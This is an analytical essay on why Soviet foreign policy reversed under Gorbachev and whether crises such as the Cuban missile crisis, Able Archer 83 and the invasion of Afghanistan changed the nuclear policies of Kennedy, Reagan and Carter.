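Konstantin Chernenko died on 10 March 1985, the third Soviet leader to die in 28 months. The next day the Politburo, the small committee of party leaders that ran the country, chose Gorbachev, who was 54. In July he replaced Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, with Eduard Shevardnadze, a regional party chief with almost no diplomatic experience. Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan in Geneva in November, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000.

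Gorbachev's military policy was more traditional. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) describe how he planned higher military spending for 1986 to 1990, although Leonid Brezhnev had capped it. He also approved an escalation of the war in Afghanistan in the hope of ending it, and agreed to send more weapons to allies in the developing world to strengthen his bargaining position.

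Arms control changed first. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan came close to agreeing on deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but the talks failed over American research into missile defence. In December 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, told the American secretary of state that the deal was "lopsided" and that Moscow had accepted it because the country couldn't remain isolated.

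The withdrawal from Afghanistan took longer. In November 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that he wanted the war over within two years. He announced the withdrawal in February 1988, and the last troops left a year later. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men and that every country had the right to choose its own system.

In 1989 Eastern Europeans took Gorbachev at his word. Poland's communists lost a partly free election in June, and by September a non-communist led the government. Hungary opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans escaped across it. On 9 November crowds crossed the Berlin Wall. Moscow had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and it still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany, but they stayed in their barracks.

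The INF Treaty alone might count as a programme change, since the superpowers had signed arms agreements in the 1970s and remained rivals. The decisions of 1988 and 1989 changed more than the Soviet government's methods, because it let its alliance fall apart when it had the troops to hold it together.

### What Gorbachev believed before 1985

Gorbachev seems to have disliked Soviet policy before he was in charge of it, which supports the view that the change of leader mattered. Goldfien, drawing on Janice Gross Stein's *Political Learning by Doing* (1994), reports that Gorbachev immediately saw the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan as a mistake. In 1983 he visited Canada, where he and the Soviet ambassador, Alexander Yakovlev, agreed on the need to "stop the cold war". Yakovlev later became one of his closest advisers. In December 1984 Gorbachev visited Britain, where he called for talks on eliminating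 nuclear weapons and told Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher that the arms race had to stop as soon as possible.

The visit to Britain is the best documented of these episodes but reveals the least about Gorbachev's beliefs. Soviet leaders had called for nuclear disarmament since the 1940s while building more weapons, so a much more traditional politician could have made the same proposal. Gorbachev's view of the invasion and his talks with Yakovlev reveal more, but scholars know about them mainly from later recollections, and by then people had good reason to remember having opposed the war.

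Gorbachev's appointments are firmer evidence, because he made them before his main reversals. He moved Gromyko out of the foreign ministry within four months and appointed people who favoured cooperation, including Shevardnadze, Yakovlev and the foreign policy adviser Anatoly Chernyaev. A leader content with the existing policy would have had little reason to replace the people who ran it.

An observer who relied on Gorbachev's speeches would have missed all this. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger analysed speeches he gave before and after he took power. By their measure, he was a traditionalist until March 1985 and an ardent reformer afterwards. Taken literally, this would mean that he changed his mind in the month of his promotion. Stein dismisses the earlier speeches as evidence of how Gorbachev thought, because Soviet politicians could not speak freely. Anyone who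 used operational codes to predict a successor's actions would face the same problem in a country where ambitious politicians have to hide their disagreements.

Gorbachev's earlier beliefs don't explain everything he did in office. Even if he had always thought the Afghan war was a mistake, he escalated it before he ended it. He may have wanted better terms, or feared how his colleagues would react to a quick defeat. Croco's work on culpability would lead us to expect some delay, since Gorbachev came from the same party leadership that had begun the war. His record before 1985 suggests his general leanings, but it gives little indication that he would give up Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

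### What the Politburo knew

There is no sign that the Politburo chose Gorbachev to end the Cold War. Gromyko nominated him on 11 March, and nobody objected. According to the record of the meeting, Gorbachev assured his colleagues that they did not need to change their policy, only to pursue it with more energy.

They did know that he was worried about the economy. In a speech in December 1984 he had said that only much faster growth would allow the country to enter the new millennium as a great power. This was an argument for economic reform, but it did not commit him to a softer foreign policy. A leader could want growth to compete more effectively with the United States, and this seems to have been part of Gorbachev's thinking at first.

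The selection effect is weaker here than it would be after an election fought over a failing war, because the vacancy arose from Chernenko's death from illness, not from the failure of Soviet policy. Economic stagnation and a run of dying leaders probably helped a younger and more vigorous candidate. But the Politburo chose Gorbachev for his energy, and most of its members had not asked for the change in foreign policy that followed. The political scientist Archie Brown argues in *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) that Gorbachev's colleagues did not realise how far his views already differed from theirs.

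### An uncommitted thinker

Stein argues that neither Soviet decline nor the rise of a younger generation can explain the direction of Gorbachev's policy, because both were compatible with several policies. She thinks the direction depended on how he understood the country's security, and that he reached this understanding mostly in office.

She describes Soviet security as an "ill-structured" problem, meaning roughly one where people disagree about both what the problem is and how to solve it. Soviet planners had long treated security as a matter of having enough missiles. When Moscow deployed new missiles aimed at Western Europe in the late 1970s, NATO responded by deploying its own, which could reach Soviet territory in minutes. A planner could conclude that the Soviet Union needed still more missiles, or that its missiles had made it less safe.

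Most senior officials had spent decades defending one approach to security, so on Jervis's view they would probably have interpreted new evidence to fit it. Gorbachev had made his career in regional politics and agriculture, so he had fewer beliefs about security to defend and was more open to experts. He was also highly motivated to find a new approach because he was committed to reform at home.

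In Stein's account, Gorbachev then learned by trial and error, revising his view of the problem when something failed and using quick feedback to decide what to try next. The INF negotiations fit this description. At Reykjavik he refused to agree to anything unless the United States limited its work on missile defence, and the summit ended without an agreement. In February 1987 he dropped this condition for intermediate-range missiles, and ten months later he signed a treaty.

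Brown found that Gorbachev's ideas became more radical in office. He began as a reformer who wanted the Soviet system to work better, but by 1988 he was ready to replace much of it. That summer he persuaded a party conference to accept contested elections for a new legislature. His changing view of politics at home probably affected his foreign policy too, because it would have been awkward to promise his own citizens a choice while denying one to Poles and Hungarians.

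Gorbachev's closest associates changed their minds at around the same time. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, even Shevardnadze and Yakovlev did not fully give up their old assumptions until 1988 or 1989, and both thought Gorbachev was slower to do so. Vadim Medvedev, another member of the leadership, recalled a gradual process, under acute economic pressure, in which "the scales fall from our eyes." This is good evidence that the leadership learned in office, though Medvedev's account also suggests that much of this learning was a response to economic pressure.

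It is harder to prove that Gorbachev changed his mind rather than just adjusting his tactics. We can't check whether he kept to the new course after the economic pressure eased, because it only increased. The best substitute is his restraint in 1989, when he was losing allies that his predecessors had considered vital. A leader who only wanted to preserve Soviet power while spending less had strong reasons to abandon that restraint.

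Even if Stein is right, Gorbachev was an unusual convert because he had much less to abandon than Shimon Peres, who had to give up a view of security he had defended in print. Gorbachev's case is therefore weak evidence on whether a leader with firm, public views on a subject can be persuaded to drop them.

### How outside ideas reached him

A leader who is open to new ideas still needs someone to supply them. The phrase "new thinking", which Gorbachev adopted for his foreign policy, came from two specialists, Anatoly Gromyko and Vladimir Lomeiko. *Russia and the Idea of the West* (English, 2000) traces the policy to an intellectual revolution among liberal academics and policy advisers.

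In his 1997 book *Ideas and International Political Change*, the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel examines how such people gained influence. He studied Moscow's research institutes, especially the Institute of World Economy and International Relations, which Yakovlev ran from 1983 to 1985. Checkel treats some of their researchers as policy entrepreneurs, who develop an idea and look for a chance to attach it to a problem leaders care about. They had few such chances under Brezhnev, because a handful of people made foreign policy and did not want their advice. Gorbachev's arrival opened a policy window, because he was looking for new ideas and already knew the institute's director.

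Some of the ideas came from abroad. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows Soviet and Western scientists who had met since the 1950s, many at the Pugwash conferences on arms control. They had long discussed using seismic instruments to detect secret nuclear tests. Soviet leaders mostly resisted inspections on their territory, which they regarded as a cover for spying. In 1986 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, helped arrange for American scientists from a private environmental group to set up their instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The technical idea was more than twenty years old, but it could not be carried out there until a Soviet leader was willing to accept it.

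Other ideas spread more quickly. West European peace researchers had proposed that armies should be able to defend their own territory but not to invade anyone else's. In October 1987 three Soviet analysts argued in an article that a country could not make itself secure by military means alone without threatening others. The cuts Gorbachev announced 14 months later included tank divisions and river-crossing units in Eastern Europe, which an invading army would have needed.

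In Evangelista's account, the centralisation of the Soviet state kept scientists with new ideas away from power for years, but once they had persuaded the leader, few people could block them. Their American colleagues could reach officials and legislators far more easily, but those officials and legislators could also obstruct a president who agreed with the scientists.

Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that the ideas had so much influence on their own. They argue that sceptical officials accepted them largely because the country's economic problems were undeniable. Evangelista agrees that shortages of money helped weaken the opposition. William Odom, a retired American general who studied the collapse of the Soviet military, found that Gorbachev's new military policy began without a well-developed analytical basis. The motive was clear, though, because much of the elite blamed military spending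 for the state of the economy.

The testimony of those involved cannot settle the matter. Holloway notes that Chernyaev described the new thinking as central to Gorbachev's policy, but Chernyaev had helped to develop it. The ideas probably had most influence on the form of the changes, since a shortage of money could explain cuts to the army but not the invitation of American scientists to a nuclear test site.

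### An economy that could not support the rivalry

Brooks and Wohlforth make the strongest case that circumstances forced Gorbachev's hand. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before Gorbachev took power, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, even on CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance. The Soviet economy had never reached 60% the size of the American one, so the Soviet Union could challenge the United States only while its economy was catching up.

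The rivalry was also expensive. In the early 1980s defence took about 15 to 20% of Soviet GDP, at least four times the American share. Moscow was subsidising Eastern Europe as well, sending it oil and raw materials in return for goods that were often too poor in quality to sell elsewhere.

These costs might explain why a government would cut back, but not why it would open up to the West. To explain the opening, Brooks and Wohlforth point to changes in how companies worked. From the late 1970s, Western and Japanese firms increasingly shared research and spread their production across many countries, particularly in industries with military uses such as computers and aerospace. The Soviet Union was cut off from this. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. Western governments restricted trade in advanced technology with the Soviet bloc,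 and Soviet officials understood that these restrictions would not ease until Soviet foreign policy softened.

Gorbachev first tried to fix the economy without changing the system, through a programme called "acceleration". Brooks and Wohlforth collected figures on its results.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 4.1% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Budget deficit as a share of GDP | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11% |
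| Internal debt as a share of GDP | 20% | 22% | 36% | 43% |

The growth in 1986 came from a good harvest. By 1988 the programme had clearly failed, and Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Gorbachev's foreign policy became radical only then. This timing fits the troop cuts and his restraint in Eastern Europe quite well, but it fits the INF Treaty and his decision to withdraw from Afghanistan less well, because both came earlier.

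Brooks and Wohlforth also tested whether ideas or circumstances did more to cause the reversal by studying the hard-liners. If new ideas caused it, officials who rejected those ideas should have wanted a different response to the same economic problems. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that the country "simply lacked the power" to oppose so many rich states. Akhromeev, another traditionalist, wrote that by the mid-1980s everyone who knew the real situation understood that foreign policy had to change. Hard-liners fought particular concessions, but Brooks and Wohlforth found no general alternative to retrenchment, their term for scaling back the country's military and foreign commitments.

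The main exception was Oleg Baklanov, who oversaw the defence industry. He told Gorbachev that the military took less than 12% of economic output and so was not a great burden. He persuaded few people and later conceded that the share might have been 15%.

### English's reply

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, criticised Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring economic explanations over other causes, especially the influence of the new thinkers. He accepted that the Soviet Union was badly overextended and that economic decline was necessary for reform to begin, but he denied that it was sufficient. He argued that the new thinkers acted on real ideals, and that Gorbachev had intended radical change all along and stressed economic necessity because it was the best way to win over colleagues who did not share his aims.

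English also questioned the hard-liners' testimony. They had obstructed arms control at the time, and he suspected that men like Yazov had gone along with Gorbachev for the sake of their careers. He cited General Makhmut Gareev as evidence that other policies were possible. Gareev said he and his superior had favoured dropping costly allies, staying out of Afghanistan and no longer matching every American weapon.

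The rejoinder *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2002) points out that Gareev's plan was itself a form of retrenchment. He wanted a smaller army and fewer troops in Eastern Europe, which was more than Gorbachev did in his first three years. But Gareev combined these cuts with a crash programme to develop military electronics, so he apparently meant to continue the rivalry more efficiently.

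Brooks and Wohlforth also clarified that they thought decline made retrenchment the most likely response, not an inevitable one. They admitted that they had not distinguished clearly enough between where the new ideas came from and why the government adopted them, and said their argument was about the second.

This narrower claim is convincing, but retrenchment is not a reversal. Gareev's plan would have cut the cost of confronting the West without ending the confrontation. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that the leadership, including Gorbachev, would happily have kept Eastern Europe if its citizens had not risen against their governments. It is harder to explain why Gorbachev didn't use force when they did.

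Wohlforth argues that cost also explains why Gorbachev did not use force in Eastern Europe in 1989. Soviet leaders had been reluctant to use force in Poland in 1980 and 1981, when they had more money. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, reportedly said they had used up their quota of foreign interventions. But in 1981 Moscow pressed Poland's own government to crush the opposition, and that government imposed martial law in December. In 1989 Gorbachev did not press Eastern Europe's rulers to do the same, although this would have cost much less than an invasion. Doing so would have risked his new relationship with the West, but he had that relationship to lose because of choices he had already made.

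The economic crisis of 1988 was also partly Gorbachev's own doing. He inherited slow growth, but the deficit and debt grew quickly under his reforms. The historian Vladislav Zubok argues, according to a review of his book in American Affairs, that these reforms, rather than the problems they were meant to fix, brought down the Soviet system. The historian Stephen Kotkin called the country before the reforms "lethargically stable". If they are right, a more cautious leader might have been under much less pressure in 1988, so the crisis can't be treated entirely as something any leader would have faced.

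More documents may not resolve the dispute. Kramer argues in *Ideology and the Cold War* that even completely open archives could not fully vindicate either side of the wider debate over power and ideology. Records can show that Gorbachev gave an economic reason for a decision, but that might have been his real reason or one he used to persuade his colleagues.

### Romanov or Grishin in his place

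The disagreement is partly about what another Soviet leader would have done. Two other Politburo members might have competed for the job in 1985: Grigory Romanov, who supervised the defence industry, and Viktor Grishin, the 70-year-old party chief in Moscow. Gorbachev removed both from the leadership within a year. We can't know how either would have handled the crisis, but we can compare what earlier leaders did under similar pressure.

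Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had noticed the decline. Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1984 contain many worried remarks about the country's weakening position. In *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, Trachtenberg reports Wohlforth's view that new ideas about policy began to reach the top leadership in 1982 and 1983. Brezhnev and his successors limited military spending and ruled out invading Poland. Andropov, who led the country from late 1982 until February 1984, had the war in Afghanistan reviewed. A Soviet adviser told Stein in an interview that Andropov concluded the war had no military solution.

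But none of them reversed the policy. Andropov's review did not cover the wider assumptions behind Soviet security policy, and in 1983 his negotiators walked out of the INF talks when NATO began deploying its missiles. That year the CIA estimated that political and economic factors would do little to restrain the growth of Soviet strategic forces. Its analysts did not expect economic decline to force a change of course soon.

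Romanov or Grishin would probably have continued in much the same way. Either might have frozen the military budget, cut aid to distant allies and eventually looked for a way out of Afghanistan. Even the conservative economic plans circulating later in the 1980s would have reduced the costs of empire. It's much harder to imagine either allowing American scientists near a nuclear test site, or standing aside while communist governments fell. Given Grishin's age, another succession before 1990 would have been quite likely, and the Politburo might then have turned to Gorbachev anyway.

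### Turnover first, then conversion

Suri (2002), in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that far-reaching change needs both personal will and favourable circumstances. Soviet economic decline made some kind of retrenchment likely under almost any leader, and it left Gorbachev's opponents without a convincing alternative. But the decline had been visible for years before 1985, and earlier leaders had responded only with caution.

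The change of leader explains why Soviet policy shifted from caution to experiment. Gorbachev disliked the arms race, had few fixed ideas about security and was willing to listen to people his predecessors had ignored. He had no plan to give up Eastern Europe when he took office, and seems to have reached that point through several years of failed policies, pressure at home and contact with advisers and foreign leaders, including Reagan, who was himself becoming more willing to negotiate. The evidence best supports the view that a new leader came to power and then changed his mind, with economic decline adding pressure for change throughout.

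Gorbachev's change of mind is the least certain part of the explanation. If he had intended radical change from the beginning, as English argues, the change of leader deserves more of the credit. If he moved only as the money ran out, as Brooks and Wohlforth argue, much of what looks like a change of mind was tactical adjustment. His early military spending is evidence against English's view, and cost alone can't easily explain why he didn't encourage repression in 1989.

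The delay also affects how researchers would classify the case. Gorbachev's clearest reversals came in his fourth and fifth years, so a study that counted only first-year changes as the work of a new leader would attribute them to an incumbent. At the end of 1986, the military budget was rising, the war in Afghanistan had escalated and he had no arms treaty. An observer could reasonably have concluded that the succession had changed little beyond the tone of Soviet policy.

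## Whether crises change leaders' minds

Gorbachev changed course over several years, as one attempt after another failed. Many specialists in nuclear policy think leaders can learn much faster when they come close to disaster. Their main example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the two countries nearly went to war. In the usual account, given by Responsible Statecraft (2022), the crisis badly shook John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a speech calling for disarmament and a ban on nuclear tests, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force that October.

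If fear of nuclear war changed these leaders' beliefs, a crisis can cause a conversion. Alternatively, a crisis may only open a policy window, letting leaders who already wanted restraint act on it. In that case, the same crisis under a different leader might lead to more weapons.

Sarah Bidgood, a researcher at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), defends the second view. She wrote her doctoral dissertation on how Cold War nuclear crises affected US-Soviet arms control and plans to write a book on the subject (IGCC, *Sarah Bidgood*). Her method resembles the one Saunders used to study Kennedy and Vietnam. She uses archives to establish what leaders believed before they took office, then traces those beliefs through the crisis and into the policies that followed.

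In an interview, *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World* (2025), Bidgood said that arms control followed some nuclear crises but not others. When it did follow, she said, it was because leaders already believed that arms control prevents nuclear war. A president who thinks a stronger deterrent prevents war could respond to the same crisis by building more weapons.

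Psychology gives some reason to expect this. People can take a near miss as proof that disaster almost happened or as proof that their precautions worked. In experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who knew about earlier near misses often took more risks than people who didn't. In a 2024 talk, *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control*, Bidgood drew on research about such "wakeup calls" and argued that the effect of a future crisis would depend on the prior beliefs of whoever was in office.

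The two views make different predictions for only one kind of leader.

| Leader's belief before the crisis | If crises teach restraint | If crises only open a window |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control prevents war | Arms control | Arms control |
| A stronger deterrent prevents war | Arms control | More weapons |

Kennedy belongs in the first row, so the treaty he signed fits both views. The archives can show that he didn't need a crisis to persuade him of the value of arms control, but they can't show that a crisis would have failed to persuade another leader. Bidgood's argument for that claim depends on the crises that produced no arms control, and she names none of them in the interview.

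### Kennedy and the test ban

Kennedy had wanted a test ban for years before his diplomacy in 1963, which can easily look like a change of mind. As a senator in 1959 he argued against resuming nuclear tests, and in 1961 he set up a government agency for arms control and disarmament. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a choice of two draft treaties. The first banned all tests and required inspections, while the second banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect the other's explosions from outside its territory. Moscow rejected both, but the treaty it signed a year later closely resembled the second. Like India's plan for the prisoners in Korea, the proposal existed before the governments were ready to agree to it.

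The Cuban missile crisis did not immediately make Kennedy and Khrushchev ready for arms control. In *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility* (2022), Bidgood explains that it left deep mistrust because the Soviet Union had placed the missiles in Cuba secretly. Arms control made almost no progress for eight months. Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year, while the United States wanted at least seven. In June 1963, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Three weeks later, Khrushchev said he would accept a test ban that excluded underground tests, which ended the dispute over inspections.

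This delay suggests that fear alone didn't bring the two sides together. But the crisis may still have made a test ban feel more urgent to Kennedy, even if he already believed in one. On 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to a ban.

The crisis may also have helped Kennedy get the treaty through the Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19. He had stood up to the Soviet Union in public, so senators could less easily accuse him of weakness. Bidgood concludes from the case that a leader who believes in arms control has a lot of freedom to pursue it. Kennedy had that freedom over the pause in testing, which he could announce on his own, but he had less over the treaty. He wanted to end all tests but settled for a partial ban, and both countries went on testing underground.

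Other conditions also favoured a partial ban. Parents in many countries were worried about radioactive fallout in milk, which a ban on atmospheric tests would reduce. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which opposed the treaty, so he had less reason to hold back for the sake of communist unity. Scholars who emphasise circumstances could use these conditions, rather than the Cuban missile crisis, to explain much of the treaty's timing.

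Both governments did learn from the crisis that they needed a faster way to communicate. Their messages had taken hours to arrive while they were trying to avoid a war, so in June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. This changed how they communicated, but it did not require either leader to think differently about nuclear weapons or the other side.

Soviet officials also drew a lesson unrelated to restraint. Soon after the crisis, the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than a thousand by 1970. After the crisis, Soviet leaders both signed a test ban and built up their forces, perhaps seeing no contradiction between the two.

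An earlier crisis, over Berlin in the summer of 1961, counts against a simple version of the window argument. Kennedy was already in office and favoured a test ban, but Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing that September and Kennedy soon did the same. A frightening crisis and a president who wanted restraint were not enough for an agreement, because the Soviet government had to want one too. In another talk, *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, Bidgood asks whether a belief in mutual restraint is enough to produce a treaty.

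Some analysts think crises do more harm than good. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostility hinders arms control and that agreements become possible once political relations improve. The eight months of deadlock after the Cuban missile crisis fit this view. But Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 helped both relations and the talks, so it's hard to say which improved first.

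### Reagan in the autumn of 1983

Reagan is a more informative case than Kennedy because he held beliefs from both rows of the table. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and also thought the United States had to build more of them first.

Beth Fischer's book *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) makes the best-known case that a crisis changed Reagan's mind. According to the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, Fischer compares two speeches. On 31 October 1983 Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, called the Soviet Union the greatest threat to American and world security. On 16 January 1984 Reagan said on television that the greatest threat to both countries was nuclear war, and he stressed their "common interests". Fischer thinks this speech was when Reagan began to seek a rapprochement with the Soviet Union.

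Fischer attributes the change to several shocks in the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In October Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on a town in Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". He also attended a Pentagon briefing on plans for nuclear war. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet forces raised the alert level of some nuclear-capable aircraft. In her view, Reagan was troubled by how close the superpowers had come to accidental war.

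Fischer considered two other explanations. Reagan faced an election in November 1984 and may have wanted to sound less dangerous. Or his more moderate advisers, Secretary of State George Shultz and National Security Adviser Robert McFarlane, may have taken over the policy. She rejected both and argued that Reagan had genuinely changed his mind.

The election can explain why Reagan gave a milder speech, but not why he kept to the new course after he had won and could not run again. The influence of his advisers is harder to rule out. The State Department's history of this period describes Shultz and others pressing for more dialogue with Moscow through 1983. In February of that year, months before the shocks, Shultz brought the Soviet ambassador to the White House to meet Reagan privately.

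The order of events that autumn is also awkward for Fischer. The airliner was shot down and Reagan saw the film before Dam gave the speech she uses as evidence of the old policy. These events may have affected Reagan before they affected his officials' speeches, but then the two speeches don't date his change of mind very precisely.

### What Reagan knew about Able Archer

The argument that Able Archer changed Reagan's mind requires him to have heard that the exercise had frightened the Soviet leadership. DiCicco (2008), in *Fear, Loathing, and Cracks in the Mirror Images*, argues that he did, and that information from Soviet defectors pushed him towards negotiation by showing him how afraid Soviet leaders were. In Levy's terms, this would be diagnostic learning, since Reagan would have changed his view of the Soviet leaders rather than of nuclear weapons.

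His diary gives this some support. On 18 November, a week after the exercise ended, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them, without being soft, that it had no intention of attacking. He had talked to Shultz that week about a private channel to Moscow.

But the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise found only one document that told Reagan about the heightened alert, an intelligence summary of 10 November. The note quotes a 1990 report by a presidential advisory board, which said American intelligence didn't learn the full extent of the alert until two weeks after the exercise. Reagan had written his diary entry by then. He could have learned about Soviet fears from other sources, such as a 16 November memorandum in which McFarlane told him that people returning from the Soviet Union had reported great anxiety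 there. The State Department's historians conclude that the reason for the diary entry "remains unclear".

McFarlane later remembered Reagan as unimpressed. In a 1988 record of McFarlane's recollections, Reagan thinks the Soviets are either paranoid in ways the United States can't let itself worry about or pretending to be afraid to intimidate it. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, published the record and points out that Reagan's diary contradicts it. The diary is better evidence of his view that November because he wrote it at the time, but he may not have settled on one view. On 28 March 1984, ten weeks after his conciliatory speech, he met his ambassador to Moscow with a question written on an index card, which the Archive has reproduced. He wanted to know whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only "huffing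 and puffing".

Historians also disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. The advisory board had little doubt that Able Archer had worried them, though it could not tell how much. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that Soviet leaders never expected an attack. The Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters, and several senior officers later said they had known it was an exercise. Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-war to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British.

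Miles's findings matter less for Reagan's conversion than for the history of the Cold War, because a president can learn from a danger that did not exist. The explanation of Reagan's conversion depends on what he heard and when, and the evidence on this is thin. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, suspected that Gordievsky's reports had changed Reagan's policy, but admitted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Turn* (2009) that he had only indirect evidence.

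### How old Reagan's views were

Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons was much older than the shocks of 1983. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, traces it to 1945. That December Reagan, then an actor, planned to read a poem at an anti-nuclear rally in Hollywood, but his film studio stopped him. In 1967 he became interested in missile defence but disliked the designs he saw because they relied on nuclear explosions to destroy incoming missiles. In March 1983 he announced a research programme for a different kind of missile defence, which he hoped would eventually make nuclear weapons unnecessary.

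His plan for reaching that goal was also old. As early as 1963 he argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with an arms race, so an American buildup would force Moscow to accept deep cuts. The Hoover Institution's article uses this history to dispute Fischer's conclusion. It notes that Reagan began his speech of January 1984 by saying that the United States had rebuilt its defences, and only then turned to cooperation. On this reading, the speech was a tactical adjustment, as Reagan had finished the first part of his plan and moved on to the second.

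One weakness of this argument is that almost any change of tone can be described as part of a plan to build strength first and negotiate later, unless the plan specifies how much strength is enough. Reagan also did little at first to suggest that he wanted an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Arms Control Legacy of Ronald Reagan* describes him as a long-time critic of arms control when he took office. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts 32 members of the Committee on the Present Danger, including Reagan, in the administration by November 1981. The group had fought earlier arms control efforts. Wittner thinks Reagan's fierce anticommunism outweighed his personal qualms about nuclear weapons.

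Lettow has an answer to part of this, which is that Reagan disliked agreements that only limited the growth of nuclear forces and proposed deep cuts from the start. In 1981 he offered to cancel the American missiles planned for Western Europe if the Soviet Union eliminated its own intermediate-range missiles. Critics said the offer was designed to fail, but the INF Treaty of 1987 had very similar terms.

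Reagan's shift also came too early for Gorbachev to have caused it. He gave his speech 14 months before Gorbachev took power, and Shultz and Gromyko agreed to start new arms talks in January 1985, while Chernenko still led the Soviet Union. But the United States signed no major arms treaty with the Soviet Union until Gorbachev had made concessions. Like Kennedy in 1961, Reagan could not get far without a willing Soviet counterpart.

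Reagan had feared nuclear war for decades, so he probably did not learn to fear it in 1983. He may have learned that Soviet leaders were afraid of an American attack, a fear he had not taken seriously before. In his memoirs he said he began to realise this in the autumn of 1983. That would be a real but fairly narrow change of belief, and it mattered mainly because he already wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. A president who trusted in deterrence could have taken Soviet fear as a sign that American policy was working.

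### Carter and the invasion of Afghanistan

A shock can also push a leader towards confrontation. In his inaugural address in January 1977, Jimmy Carter said his ultimate goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons. In June 1979 he and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Carter told a television interviewer that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else the Soviets had done during his presidency.

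Carter's policy changed within weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, cut grain sales to the Soviet Union and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. In January 1980 he declared that the United States would use force if necessary to stop an outside power from taking control of the Persian Gulf.

Studies of Carter's operational code are consistent with what he told the interviewer. Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young scored his speeches in a 1998 article and found that he described the political world as more hostile after the invasion. The change may partly reflect what Carter needed to tell the public, as may the change in George W. Bush's scores after the attacks of September 2001. Carter also had strong political reasons to look tough. Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage, Senator Edward Kennedy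 was challenging him for the Democratic nomination, and Reagan was preparing to run against him.

Carter had also begun to take a harder line before the invasion. In the summer of 1979 he approved a new long-range missile and secret non-military aid to Afghan rebels. Two weeks before Soviet troops crossed the border, NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had been urging him to confront Moscow for much longer. The invasion may have settled an argument within his government as much as it changed his mind.

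Carter is only partly a counterexample to the idea that crises strengthen what leaders already believe, because the invasion of Afghanistan seems to have changed his view of the Soviet leaders but not his view of nuclear weapons. He had wanted better relations with Moscow, and the invasion turned him against it. But he still believed in arms control. He postponed the vote on SALT II without withdrawing the treaty, and he said that the United States would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did.

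The kind of shock may matter. A near-war can make both sides fear their own weapons, whereas an invasion draws attention to the invader. The Cuban missile crisis had both effects, which may be why it was followed by mistrust and a test ban within a year.

### Evidence that would count against prior beliefs

The three presidents' records suggest that a crisis often makes a leader's existing beliefs more urgent and gives the leader an opportunity to act on them. Bidgood concludes from her research that electing leaders who already value arms control is more likely to revive it than waiting for events to change leaders' minds. This evidence favours new leaders over changed minds as the source of reversals, though it covers only American presidents and a small number of crises.

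The clearest evidence against her argument would be a leader who moved from the second row of the table to the first, with private records from before and after the crisis confirming the change of mind. Several such leaders would show that crises can make people favour restraint when they did not before.

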